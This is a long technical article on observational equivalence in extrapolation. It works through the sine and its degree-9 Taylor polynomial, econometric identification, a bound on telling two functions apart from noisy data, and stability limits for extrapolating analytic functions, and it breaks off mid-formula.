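# Observational equivalence in extrapolation tests: why a model can fit its training range and be wrong outside it

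## Two functions that agree where the data are

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when the available kind of data cannot distinguish them. The term comes from econometrics and is now also used in machine learning, particularly in work on extrapolation, where a modeller fits a model to inputs from one range and uses it on inputs from another. Two functions can agree so closely on the first range that measurements there do not distinguish them, yet differ greatly on the second. A model that fits those measurements may follow either function on the second range, or neither.

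### The sine and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial

A Taylor polynomial copies a function near one point. At that point it has the same value as the function and the same derivatives, up to the polynomial's degree. For sin x around x = 0, the degree-9 version is

T₉(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!
= x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

The full Taylor series of the sine has infinitely many terms and equals the sine at every x. T₉ keeps only the first five, and the first term it omits is −x¹¹/11!, or −x¹¹/39,916,800. The large divisor makes this term negligible when x is small, but doubling x multiplies the term by 2¹¹ = 2,048. As x moves away from zero, the polynomial therefore stays very close to the sine at first and then diverges abruptly.

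| x | sin x | T₉(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 ≈ 1.571 | 1 | 1.0000035 | 0.0000035 |
| 3 | 0.1411 | 0.1453 | 0.0042 |
| π ≈ 3.142 | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | −0.7568 | −0.6617 | 0.0951 |
| 5 | −0.9589 | 0.0896 | 1.0486 |
| 2π ≈ 6.283 | 0 | 11.90 | 11.90 |
| 3π ≈ 9.425 | 0 | 795.87 | 795.87 |

At 3π the five terms add up to roughly 9.4 − 139.5 + 619.7 − 1,310.6 + 1,616.9 = 795.9. In the full series, the later terms cancel this sum and leave zero. For negative inputs, the values are the same with opposite signs.

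Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, open their experiments with this pair. They train models on [−π, π] and test them on [π, 3π], and they put the largest relative deviation between the two functions on the training range at under 1.1%. That figure matches 0.0069 divided by the sine's average size on the range, which is 2/π or about 0.637. (It cannot be a point-by-point percentage, since the sine is zero at π.)

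### Inside and outside the training window

Suppose someone has measured y at a few hundred inputs between −π and π and wants a rule that gives y from x. The interval [−π, π] is the *training window*, the range of inputs from which the training data come. The *generating function* is the function that produced the data, before any measurement error. If that is the sine, then T₉ is a *rival function*, a different function that agrees with the generating function on the training window to within a stated tolerance, here 0.007.

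*Interpolation* is predicting y at a new input inside the training window, and *extrapolation* is predicting it at an input outside. An *extrapolation test* compares a model's predictions with the truth at inputs outside the window. Machine-learning papers often use the broader term *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs outside the window are the simplest case.

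Real measurements also contain *noise*, random error added to the generating function's value. If the errors are typically around 0.1, they are about fourteen times the largest gap between the sine and T₉ on the window, and a scatter plot of the data looks as much like one curve as the other. Averaging over many measurements reduces the noise, so whether the data can distinguish the two functions depends on the sample size as well as the gap and the noise. An exact bound relates these three quantities.

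Without noise, the two functions are easy to tell apart, because one exact reading at x = 3 gives either 0.141 or 0.145. Aguilar and colleagues therefore call their noise-free version of the pair fully identifiable. But the neural network they trained on raw, noise-free sine values levelled off outside the window and followed neither curve. Data can be sufficient to choose between two candidates even when a particular learning method, which never compares them, learns a different function.

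Modellers usually check a fitted model against *held-out data*. They set aside some of the measurements, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its training points, noise included. *Cross-validation* repeats the procedure in rotation. For example, the modeller cuts the data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, does this once for each part, and averages the scores. Both checks draw their test points from the same window as the training points, so a good score is evidence about interpolation. If one candidate is exactly the sine and the other exactly T₉, their predictions at any held-out point differ by at most 0.0069.

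How a model continues past π therefore depends on *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one of several hypotheses that fit the data equally well. This bias can come from the method itself or from a *feature map*, a transformation of the inputs before fitting. For example, if a modeller replaces x with the pair (sin x, cos x), every prediction repeats with period 2π, whatever the data are.

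### Where the vocabulary comes from

In the 1940s, economists at the Cowles Commission, a research institute, were working on equations that no amount of data could determine. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, illustrated the problem with the market for a single good. Each observation is a price p and a quantity q at which a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift at random from one period to the next. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the result as the demand line. If the average demand line is q = 10 − p and the average supply line is q = 2 + p, the fake line is q = 7.33 − 0.33p. It slopes downwards, as a demand line should, and every observation that satisfies the two true equations also satisfies the fake one if its random shift is mixed in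 the same proportions. But its slope implies that buyers respond to price only a third as strongly as they really do. Without further assumptions, no statistical analysis can show that the demand line is fake, however many observations there are.

An extra assumption can distinguish the demand equation from a mixture of supply and demand. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but does not appear in the demand equation, then any mixture of the two equations will contain rainfall and so cannot be mistaken for demand. Koopmans made this precise by distinguishing a *structure*, which is a particular set of equations with a particular distribution of the random shifts, from a *model*, which is the set of structures the economist is willing to consider. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution of the observed variables. A structure is *identifiable*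 within a model if no other structure in the model is observationally equivalent to it.

Identifiability always depends on assumptions, which may be false. Ten exact points determine a unique polynomial of degree at most nine, but that polynomial is wrong if the points came from a sine. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, warned that an investigator should choose a model from prior knowledge, and possibly for simplicity, but never because it makes the quantities of interest identifiable. They also distinguished identifiability from sampling error. Their definition assumes exact knowledge of the distribution of the observed variables, which larger samples approach but never reach.

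Work on extrapolation has adapted these definitions. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) restricts the comparison to the training domain, and counts two parameterizations as observationally equivalent when they reproduce the same law there. Aguilar and colleagues add a tolerance, treating two functions as equivalent on a window if the root-mean-square gap between them over the training inputs is no more than a stated amount. T₉ is equivalent to the sine only within a tolerance, but some far cruder functions are equivalent to it even under the strict definition. For example, the function that equals sin x between −π and π and zero everywhere else is continuous and agrees with the sine exactly on the window, so no measurements from the window, however precise, could rule it out.

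The meaning of "identifiable" has shifted over time. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone. In extrapolation, the thing to identify is usually how the generating function continues outside the training range. This continuation is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely.

Koopmans argued that knowing the distribution of the observed variables is enough for prediction if the structure stays the same between the observation and forecast periods. Identification becomes necessary when the structure changes, for instance because a government changes its tax rates. Extrapolation poses a similar problem. The sine function does not change at π, but the forecaster has left the range where the candidate functions agree.

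A dispute over monetary policy in the 1970s shows the same pattern. According to the natural-rate theories, in their strong form, only *unexpected* changes in variables like the money supply affect output and unemployment. In the competing "unnatural" theories, expected changes matter too. Thomas Sargent's *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1976, gave the problem its name in this setting. His *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* explains it more plainly, using two equations. One predicts output from past output and past money, and the other from past output and the unexpected part of past money. While the central bank follows one fixed rule, expected money is a fixed combination of earlier money and output, so regrouping the terms turns one equation into the other. The two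 therefore fit the data equally well, with the same residual in every period, but their policy implications differ. If the first equation still holds after the rule changes, the bank can steady output by reacting to the economy, whereas if the second still holds, no such predictable rule is better than another.

Only data from more than one regime can distinguish the two equations. Sargent and Salih Neftci looked for a break in post-war American policy and found one in 1965. They could reject the hypothesis that the first equation had stayed stable across the break (significance level 0.002) but could not quite reject it for the second (0.062, against the conventional 0.05). Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", which seems right for such a thin margin. The design was still sound, because a change of regime can separate the two equations roughly as an input beyond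 π separates the sine from T₉.

Philosophers discuss a wider version of the problem as the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, calls the relevant variety "contrastive", meaning that evidence that supports one theory may support others equally well. The entry uses curve-fitting as an example. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is a well-known related problem. Some underdetermination would be permanent. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, so no observation could decide between the two. The sine and T₉ are a case of what the philosopher Larry Sklar called *transient*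 underdetermination, because the existing evidence doesn't decide between them but further evidence would. At 2π the sine is 0 and T₉ is nearly 12, so a single rough measurement there is enough to tell them apart.

Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, similarly distinguishes theories that merely fit the same data from theories that share every observable consequence. Worrall adds that a rival which fits the same data need not be equally well supported by them. The question of support also arises for formulas, because a scientist may have good reasons to prefer a sine to a polynomial with five oddly related coefficients. However, those reasons cannot come from the fit.

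### Three separate questions

Discussions of extrapolation often conflate three questions: whether the model predicts well inside the training range, whether it predicts well outside it, and whether it has the right *mechanism*. A mechanism is the rule or computation by which a natural or learned system turns inputs into outputs.

T₉ shows that accuracy inside the window does not guarantee accuracy outside it, and large models have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They examined systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and repeated the training with different arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's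 starting weights. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular kind of behaviour. This variation is evidence of underspecification, because models that had all learned the same wrong rule from the training data should have failed in the same way.

Accuracy outside the window does not establish the mechanism either. The sine's Taylor polynomial of degree 29 differs from the sine by less than 0.0002 at 3π, so it would pass an extrapolation test on [π, 3π] almost perfectly. At 5π it is about 1,180, where the sine is 0. The test eliminates T₉ and extends the range over which a passing model is known to match the sine, but that model could still be a polynomial. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly argues that trained models can achieve high OOD performance by accident and may still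 fail unexpectedly.

A model can also have the right form and still extrapolate badly. The function sin(0.99x) has the same form as sin(x), with a frequency 1% too low. It is off by only about 0.09 at x = 3π, but the two waves drift steadily out of phase, and around x = 100π one is the mirror image of the other. Its errors there make it look no better than a bad guess, although its only fault is a slightly low frequency.

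Even if a model matched the sine function at every x, that would not fully show how the model computes it. Much mathematical software computes a sine by shifting the angle into a short interval and evaluating a polynomial there. The outputs are correct everywhere, to within rounding. Whether a model that worked this way would have "learned the sine" depends on whether the claim is about the function or the steps that compute it.

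Several kinds of evidence bear on how these questions connect. There are theorems about what one can determine from data within a window. There are also experiments on known functions, where the experimenter can check which continuation an equation-finding program or a neural network has produced. Tests on measured data, such as the orbits of exoplanets, and inspection of the computations inside trained networks help address a harder question, whether a model that predicts well beyond its window does so for the right reason.

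## How much data inside the window can tell two functions apart

Aguilar and colleagues give a bound that relates the gap between two candidate functions, the noise and the sample size. It limits how well any method can choose between the functions using data from inside the training window.

### The bound

Suppose the generating function is one of two known candidates, P₁ or P₂. The data consist of n independent random inputs from the window, each with a reading equal to the generating function's value there plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A *test* is any rule for choosing between the candidates based on these data. The rule may be randomized, and it may use the exact formulas of both candidates and the value of σ.

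Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the candidates. To calculate it, square the difference P₁(x) − P₂(x), average over the distribution of training inputs, and take the square root. The bound depends on the ratio

t = √n · ε / σ.

Averaging n readings shrinks their random error from σ to σ/√n, so t is the gap measured in units of the noise that remains after pooling all the data. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, in the worse of the two cases, no test is right with probability greater than

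Φ(t/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Φ(z) is 50% at z = 0, about 84% at z = 1 and 95% at z = 1.645.

The success rate has to be measured in the worse case because a rule that ignores the data and always returns "sine" is right whenever the sine is true. That rule is wrong whenever T₉ is true, so its success rate in the worse case is zero. A coin toss is right 50% of the time in both cases, so if the ceiling is only slightly above 50%, even the best rule that uses the data does little better than a coin toss.

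### Why it holds

The proof begins with a test's average success over the two cases instead of its success in the worse one. Any upper limit on the average applies to the worse case too, because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than their mean. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) also starts from average risk to derive an older inequality of this type.

With the inputs x₁, …, xₙ fixed, the n readings are the coordinates of a single point in n-dimensional space. The point scatters around the centre (P₁(x₁), …, P₁(xₙ)) if P₁ is true, and around (P₂(x₁), …, P₂(xₙ)) if P₂ is true. The scatter is the same in every direction, and the squared distance between the two centres, S², is the sum of the squared gaps between P₁ and P₂ at the n inputs.

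Only the point's position along the line joining the two centres helps determine which candidate is true. So the problem is to decide which of two bell curves, each with standard deviation σ and with centres S apart, produced a single number. The best rule puts the cutoff halfway between the centres, where the curves cross. It fails when noise pushes the number more than S/2 toward the other centre, so it succeeds with probability Φ(S/(2σ)). The appendix of *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) contains the same one-dimensional calculation.

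With Gaussian noise, the best rule for choosing between two candidate functions is to compute each one's sum of squared errors on the data and choose the one with the smaller sum. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about choosing between two probability distributions, no other rule can do better on average. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes that the lemma also implies that every test has some chance of error unless the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common. Gaussian distributions always overlap, so no finite sample can make the choice certain.

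The last step allows for random inputs, which make S vary from one dataset to another, with S² averaging nε². The success probability Φ(S/2σ) is a concave function of S², meaning that it rises more and more slowly as S² grows. By Jensen's inequality, its average is therefore at most its value at S² = nε², which is Φ(√n·ε/2σ), or Φ(t/2). If the experimenter fixes the inputs in advance, this step is unnecessary and the least-squares rule attains this upper limit exactly.

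Aguilar and colleagues credit the technique to earlier statisticians. It is a version of the two-point method, which Lucien Le Cam used to prove limits on estimation. An estimator that was too precise could tell two nearby values apart more reliably than any test can, so no such estimator exists. *Statistical decision theory in thermodynamics* (2026) works through the standard example of estimating the mean of a bell curve with variance σ² from n draws. In this example, the method shows that the worst-case squared error must be at least 4/27 (about 0.15) times σ²/n, although the best unbiased estimator has an error of σ²/n.

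Part of that slack comes from Pinsker's inequality, which the usual version uses to approximate the overlap between two distributions. Aguilar and colleagues instead use the exact overlap of two bell curves. In their example, with n = 200, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, the usual version gives a ceiling of 100%, which is no constraint, while the exact version gives 84%.

### The sine and T₉ in numbers

On the 128 evenly spaced inputs in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment, the root-mean-square gap between the sine and T₉ is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's own root-mean-square size. With 200 readings and noise of 0.1,

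t = 14.14 × 0.0016 / 0.1 = 0.226,

and the ceiling is Φ(0.113), or 54.5%. A ceiling of 95% requires t = 2 × 1.645 = 3.29, and therefore n = (3.29 × 0.1 / 0.0016)², which is about 42,300 readings. Because n depends on the square of σ/ε, cutting the noise to a tenth cuts the required number to a hundredth, about 423.

| Noise σ | Ceiling, n = 200 | Ceiling, n = 2,000 | Ceiling, n = 20,000 | Readings for a 95% ceiling |
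|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 51.4% | 54.5% | 4.2 million |
| 0.1 | 54.5% | 64.0% | 87.1% | 42,300 |
| 0.01 | 87.1% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 423 |

These figures depend somewhat on how the gap is averaged. Averaging over the continuous interval instead of the 128-point grid gives an ε of 0.00145 and changes the last two entries in the right-hand column to 51,400 and 514. The grid gives a larger ε because it includes both endpoints, where the gap is widest.

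The location of the readings also matters. About nine-tenths of the total squared gap comes from the outermost tenth of the window, where inputs are more than 0.9π from zero. If the experimenter took every reading at x = π, where the gap is 0.0069, about 2,260 readings would be enough for 95% success at σ = 0.1. Fewer would be enough slightly beyond π, and Aguilar and colleagues have a companion result for that case.

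No method of analysing the same data can beat the ceiling. Cross-validation scores every point once, which for two fixed formulas amounts to the least-squares comparison above. A single held-out set is worse. If the modeller reserves a fifth of the 200 readings and compares the candidates only on those 40 points, the ceiling falls to 52%. Considering more candidates doesn't help either, because the same ceiling applies to any larger set that includes these two. A modeller with good reason to expect a sine can choose it and will usually be right, but almost entirely because of that prior knowledge rather than the readings.

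### Low noise, near agreement and exact agreement

Aguilar and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the *noise-dominated* regime, √n·ε is much smaller than σ and the ceiling is close to 50%. In the *signal-dominated* regime, √n·ε is much larger than σ and the ceiling is close to 100%, so the bound places no useful limit on any test. They locate the boundary with a simpler, slightly weaker form of the bound, ½ + t/(2√(2π)), which reaches 100% when t is about 2.5. For 200 readings of the sine and T₉, this happens at a noise level of about 0.009. With much less noise than that, a modeller who knows both formulas can tell them apart from data inside the window.

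The situation is different for a modeller who must estimate the formulas, as one of Aguilar and colleagues' own experiments suggests. They generated 200 readings from the sine on the window [−π, 0], with noise of 0.01. They then used five-fold cross-validation to choose among four models fitted by least squares: a combination of sin x and cos x, a polynomial of degree 7, a polynomial of degree 9, and a straight line. This selected the sine–cosine model in 244 of 300 trials (81%) and one of the two polynomials in the other 56.

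Aguilar and colleagues place this experiment in the signal-dominated regime and attribute the failures to overfitting. But the regime depends on which rival function is compared with the sine. A polynomial with free coefficients can follow the sine much more closely than T₉ does, because a Taylor polynomial is built to be accurate near one point. The best polynomial of degree 7 stays within 0.000007 of the sine throughout [−π, 0]. For this polynomial and the sine, t is about 0.007 and the ceiling is 50.1%, so the experiment is deep in the noise-dominated regime.

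The 81% success rate is therefore weak evidence that cross-validation can recognise a sine. If the degree-7 polynomial had generated the readings instead, cross-validation would have wrongly picked the sine–cosine model about 81% of the time. As *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* explains, the probability of any given answer can change by no more than the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of the data, which here is about 0.3 percentage points.

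Cross-validation probably tends to select the sine–cosine model because that model has fewer coefficients to estimate, so noise disturbs its predictions less. When Aguilar and colleagues varied the noise from 0.001 to 1, cross-validation's success rate stayed at around 80%, which fits this explanation. If cross-validation had been detecting a misfit in the polynomials, it should have succeeded more often with less noise.

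At a noise level of 0.01, telling the sine from the best degree-7 polynomial with 95% success would take about 48 million readings, and telling it from the best degree-9 polynomial would take about a trillion. Polynomials of higher degree can come arbitrarily close to the sine. Each still differs from it by some positive amount, so enough data would distinguish any particular one, but no single sample size is large enough to distinguish them all.

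If two functions coincide everywhere on the window, then ε and t are zero, and the ceiling is 50% for every sample size and noise level. The sine and the function that drops to zero outside the window are one such pair.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* are better-known results about the limits of learning from data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a forecaster who predicts on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. Whatever rule the forecaster follows, it makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

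*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves similar results for learning in general. It measures error only at inputs absent from the training data. By this measure, for any two algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first does better as on which the second does. This holds even when the first algorithm uses cross-validation and the second uses "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the model with the worst score.

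Counting all target functions equally is a strong assumption because it makes the values at unseen inputs independent of the values already seen, so learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified this weighting. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats it as a mathematical tool and does not defend it as a description of the world. He argues that an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it is applied to, and that the universal preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about those problems that no one has managed to formalise.

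Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every procedure that works from data alone must have an inductive bias. They reply that many standard algorithms also take a second input, a *model* in much the same sense as Koopmans's, which is a set of hypotheses to choose from. The user has to justify the model, but the algorithm can be proved to make good use of it. Suppose an algorithm chooses, from N classifiers, the one with the fewest errors on n training examples. The chosen classifier's expected error rate is then at most √(ln N / 2n) above that of the best classifier in the set. With 100 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this margin is 1.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that chose the classifier with the most errors would approach the worst one in the set. This is a reason to prefer the ordinary algorithm that doesn't depend on any claim about the universe as a whole.

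However, the guarantee requires the test examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this condition can be relaxed only slightly. Extrapolation violates it. A comparable guarantee for the sine and T₉ would cover new inputs inside the window, where choosing the wrong function adds almost no error. The root-mean-square gap between the two functions is 0.0016 there, whereas Aguilar and colleagues put it at about 230 on [π, 3π].

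Aguilar and colleagues contrast the no-free-lunch theorems, which need an enormous family of possible targets and give the same result at every sample size, with the testing bound, which needs only two functions and loosens as data accumulate. Assuming smoothness overcomes the no-free-lunch problem because it links the values at neighbouring inputs. If a function's slope never exceeds 1 in size, exact readings at 0.50 and 0.52 determine its value at 0.51 to within 0.01. But the sine and T₉ are both infinitely differentiable and have slopes between −1 and 1 throughout the window, so this assumption does not favour either of them. Readings from beyond the window do separate them. If every value were unrelated to every other, those readings would not help the modeller predict the value at the next input.

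Aguilar and colleagues conclude that assuming more regularity does not separate the sine from T₉, which is true if the regularity is assumed only inside the window. An assumption about the whole line can exclude T₉. For example, a slope limit of 1 everywhere would exclude it, because its slope at 2π is about 21. But a function that obeyed this limit and matched the sine perfectly up to π could still take any value between −3.14 and 3.14 at 2π. Narrowing that range requires stronger assumptions, such as those that give error bounds for analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point.

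## What smoothness guarantees beyond the window

If a function is analytic on the whole line, its exact values on any interval, however short, fix its values everywhere. *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) gives this standard result for functions of any number of variables. Exact values around a point give every derivative there, the derivatives give the Taylor series, and the series gives the function on a wider interval, where the procedure can start again. One step is enough for the sine, because its Taylor series at zero converges for every x. Exact values on [0, 0.1] would therefore rule out T₉ and every other analytic rival.

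Having derivatives of every order is a weaker property and doesn't determine how a function continues beyond the window. One example uses the function that equals 0 up to x = π and exp(−1/(x − π)²) after that. The exponential shrinks faster than any power of x − π as x approaches π, so every derivative at π exists and equals zero. Adding 1,000 times this function to the sine changes nothing up to π and adds about 904 at 2π. The sum is still infinitely differentiable, so a modeller who assumes only infinite differentiability can continue the data to any value beyond π.

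### What error does to the argument

At zero, the sine and T₉ first differ in their eleventh derivative, which is −1 for the sine and 0 for T₉. To estimate that derivative from readings 0.1 apart, the modeller has to divide by 0.1¹¹, which multiplies any error in the readings by a hundred billion or more.

No cleverer procedure avoids the problem. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if an analytic function is known only to within some error ε on a set, however small ε is, nothing follows about its size at any point outside. *Chebyshev polynomials* provide concrete examples. The one of degree n, written Cₙ here, satisfies Cₙ(cos θ) = cos nθ, so it stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1]. Outside that interval it grows as fast as any polynomial of its degree with that property can. The function

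sin x + 0.001 · C₂₀(x/π)

is analytic everywhere and within 0.001 of the sine on [−π, π], but at 2π it is about 137 million. Higher degrees give larger values still.

### A bound on an ellipse around the window

To get a guarantee, the modeller needs a limit on the function's size beyond the data. The usual place to impose it is the complex plane. An analytic function also accepts complex inputs z = x + iy close to the real line, and how far it extends there determines how well polynomials approximate it. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, work out what such a limit is worth when the window is [−1, 1]. Their result uses these quantities:

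- ρ, a number greater than 1, sets the size of an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1. Its two semi-axes add up to ρ, and it crosses the real line at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2.
- Q is a limit on the size of the function f everywhere inside the ellipse, where f must be analytic.
- ε is the largest error in any reading. There are N + 1 readings, equally spaced across the window.
- x is the point where the modeller wants a prediction, between 1 and the edge of the ellipse.

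From x and ρ they calculate

r(x) = (x + √(x² − 1)) / ρ  and  α(x) = −log r(x) / log ρ.

As x moves from the edge of the data to the edge of the ellipse, r rises from 1/ρ to 1 and α falls from 1 to 0. If there are enough readings, a suitable polynomial fit has an error at x of at most a constant times

Q/(1 − r(x)) · (ε/Q)^α(x).

The "constant" depends on ρ and, weakly, on ε. For fixed x the error is thus of order ε^α(x), so if the readings have d correct digits, the extrapolation to x has about α(x)·d.

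The fractional power α comes from choosing the polynomial's degree, M, to balance two errors. Demanet and Townsend write f as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials. Because f is no larger than Q on the ellipse, the coefficient of Cₙ is at most 2Q/ρⁿ. Outside the window Cₙ(x) grows roughly like (ρr)ⁿ, so stopping at degree M leaves a truncation error of about Q·r^M. Errors in the readings also disturb the fitted coefficients, and the growth of the polynomials magnifies that disturbance to about ε(ρr)^M. Raising M reduces the truncation error but increases the disturbance. The two are equal when ρ^M = Q/ε, and substituting that degree gives α.

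Demanet and Townsend also prove that no method does essentially better in general. They construct a function

g(x) = ((ρ − 1)/ρ) · Σ Cₙ(x)/ρⁿ,

where the sum runs over every n greater than K, and K is log(1/ε)/log ρ rounded down. On the window each Cₙ is at most 1 in size, so g is at most ε. Outside, the terms shrink only like rⁿ, and g(x) is at least a constant times ε^α(x)/(1 − r). (It is analytic in the ellipse, and bounded in every slightly smaller one.) Now suppose that every reading is exactly zero. The true function could be zero, or it could be g with errors that happen to cancel it. Whatever number a method returns at x, it is off by at least g(x)/2 in one of these cases. The argument makes no reference to how the method works, so it applies to rational functions and neural networks as much as to polynomials.

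### A worked case

The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth and bounded on the whole real line, but for complex inputs it blows up at z = ±i, where 1 + z² = 0. The largest ellipse with foci at ±1 whose interior excludes these points has a semi-minor axis of 1. The squares of its semi-axes must differ by 1, so its semi-major axis is √2. Hence ρ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, and the guarantee ends at x = √2 ≈ 1.414, even though the function is smooth there, with value 1/3.

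The table gives the digits that remain correct for readings with errors of 10⁻⁶ and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the latter being the precision of standard computer arithmetic. The calculation uses Q = 1 and omits the other factors. Strictly, the theorem needs a slightly smaller ellipse because the function is unbounded near ±i.

| x | r(x) | α(x) | Digits left from 6 | Digits left from 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
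| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 6.0 | 15.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Half the accurate digits are lost at x = 1.1, a twentieth of the window's length past its edge. At x = 1.2, an error of one in a million grows to about 0.017, leaving about two of the six digits. The factor 1/(1 − r), which is 4.4 there, raises the error to 0.08, leaving closer to one digit.

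### When more readings help

For an error of 10⁻⁶, the best degree in this example is about 15. Demanet and Townsend's condition for a stable fit is that the degree be no more than half of √N, so a fit of degree 15 needs roughly a thousand readings. Adding more readings within the window doesn't improve the guarantee if all one knows about the errors is that none exceeds ε. A badly calibrated instrument could produce errors equal to g at every reading, even if there were a million of them.

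Independent random errors of standard deviation s are different, because the fit averages them, which shrinks the disturbance by a factor of √N. Demanet and Townsend show that the expected error then goes to zero at every x inside the ellipse if the degree grows only as fast as the logarithm of N, but they call the required number of readings "quite prohibitive". Balancing the two error terms as before gives an error of order (s/√N)^α(x). At x = 1.2 in the example, one more correct digit would require about six million times as many readings.

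This task is harder than choosing between two known formulas, as in the testing bound, because the modeller must allow for every function that satisfies the assumptions.

### How fast the digits go

How quickly accuracy is lost depends heavily on the shape of the region where the modeller can assume a bound on the function. In one case Trefethen analyses, the modeller knows the function to d digits on a disk of radius 1 and knows it is bounded on a larger disk of radius R. The number of accurate digits then falls in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the centre, and half remain at a distance of √R. Ellipses behave in much the same way.

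The other shape is a long strip. Suppose the function is analytic and bounded in a strip that extends 1 unit to either side of the real line, and the data cover only the strip's end. The fraction of correct digits that survives at distance x from that end is then about (4/π)·e^(−πx/2), which falls tenfold with every 1.47 units. At a distance of 2π it is about 1/15,000, so three correct digits there would require about 45,000 in the data. Over the same distance, the textbook procedure of moving from one Taylor series to the next divides the number of correct digits by about 26 million.

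Better measurement is therefore almost useless in a strip, because doubling the number of correct digits extends the reach by only about 0.44 units. *Static Bounds on Thermal Fast Scrambling* (2026), a physics paper, reaches a similar conclusion for a strip along the whole real line. If a function is smaller than 1/n on an interval, the bound on the strip keeps it small only out to a distance of order log(log n). The paper gives functions that become large at about that distance, so a better proof could not extend the range.

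These are worst cases, and extrapolation often works better in practice. Trefethen points out that functions in applications are usually analytic everywhere except at a few isolated singularities, which is a much stronger property than being analytic in a corridor. Rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials, can exploit this property because they can have singularities too. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025), a review of one popular algorithm for fitting them, compares a degree-30 polynomial with a degree-7 rational function, fitted to tanh x on [−1, 1]. The polynomial has no accuracy beyond the ellipse through the nearest singularities, while the rational function stays accurate well past it.

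The review also describes a "one-wavelength principle". When the fit is accurate to 13 digits, the algorithm can often follow an oscillating function for about one wavelength past the data, and with 26 digits for about two. One wavelength of the sine is 2π, the length of the range on which Aguilar and colleagues test their models. But no known theorem explains the principle, and measured data rarely have 13 correct digits. If the proportion held at lower accuracy, a fit accurate to three digits would follow the function for about a quarter of a wavelength. The review also warns that the algorithm typically fails on noisy data unless the user sets its tolerance above the noise.

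### Functions with no singularities at all

The sine is analytic in the entire complex plane, so the ellipse can be any size. But a larger ellipse increases Q, because the sine grows exponentially in the imaginary direction. With an error of 0.0069 on the window [−π, π], Demanet and Townsend's formula allows errors above 100 at 2π for every ρ, even without its constant.

In *Stable Soft Extrapolation of Entire Functions*, Batenkov, Demanet and Mhaskar (2018) study such functions, assuming that |f(z)| is at most e^(τ|z|) for every complex z, where τ limits how quickly the function can vary. The distance over which prediction is possible then grows like (1/τ)·log(1/ε), and they prove that no method does essentially better. Each further correct digit extends this distance by about the same amount, whereas in a strip each further step requires ten times as many digits.

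Like the sine, T₉ meets this assumption with τ = 1, since none of its terms is larger than the matching term in the series for e^|z|. So the assumption can't exclude T₉. The two functions differ by at most 0.0069 on the window, and log(1/0.0069) is about 5. They separate visibly between x = 4 and x = 5. The theorem gives only how the distance scales, not its exact value, so the closeness of 5 to the point where they separate is partly luck.

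A related class is the *band-limited* functions, which consist of waves with frequencies below some maximum. For these, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Rates for Optimal Recovery of Bandlimited Functions from Localized Oversampling*, calculate how well the best method can do with exact readings at n consecutive whole numbers ending at 0. If the frequency limit is δ, which must be less than π, and the integral of f² over the whole line is at most 1, the worst error between 0 and 1 lies between

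√(δ/π) · sinⁿ(δ/2)

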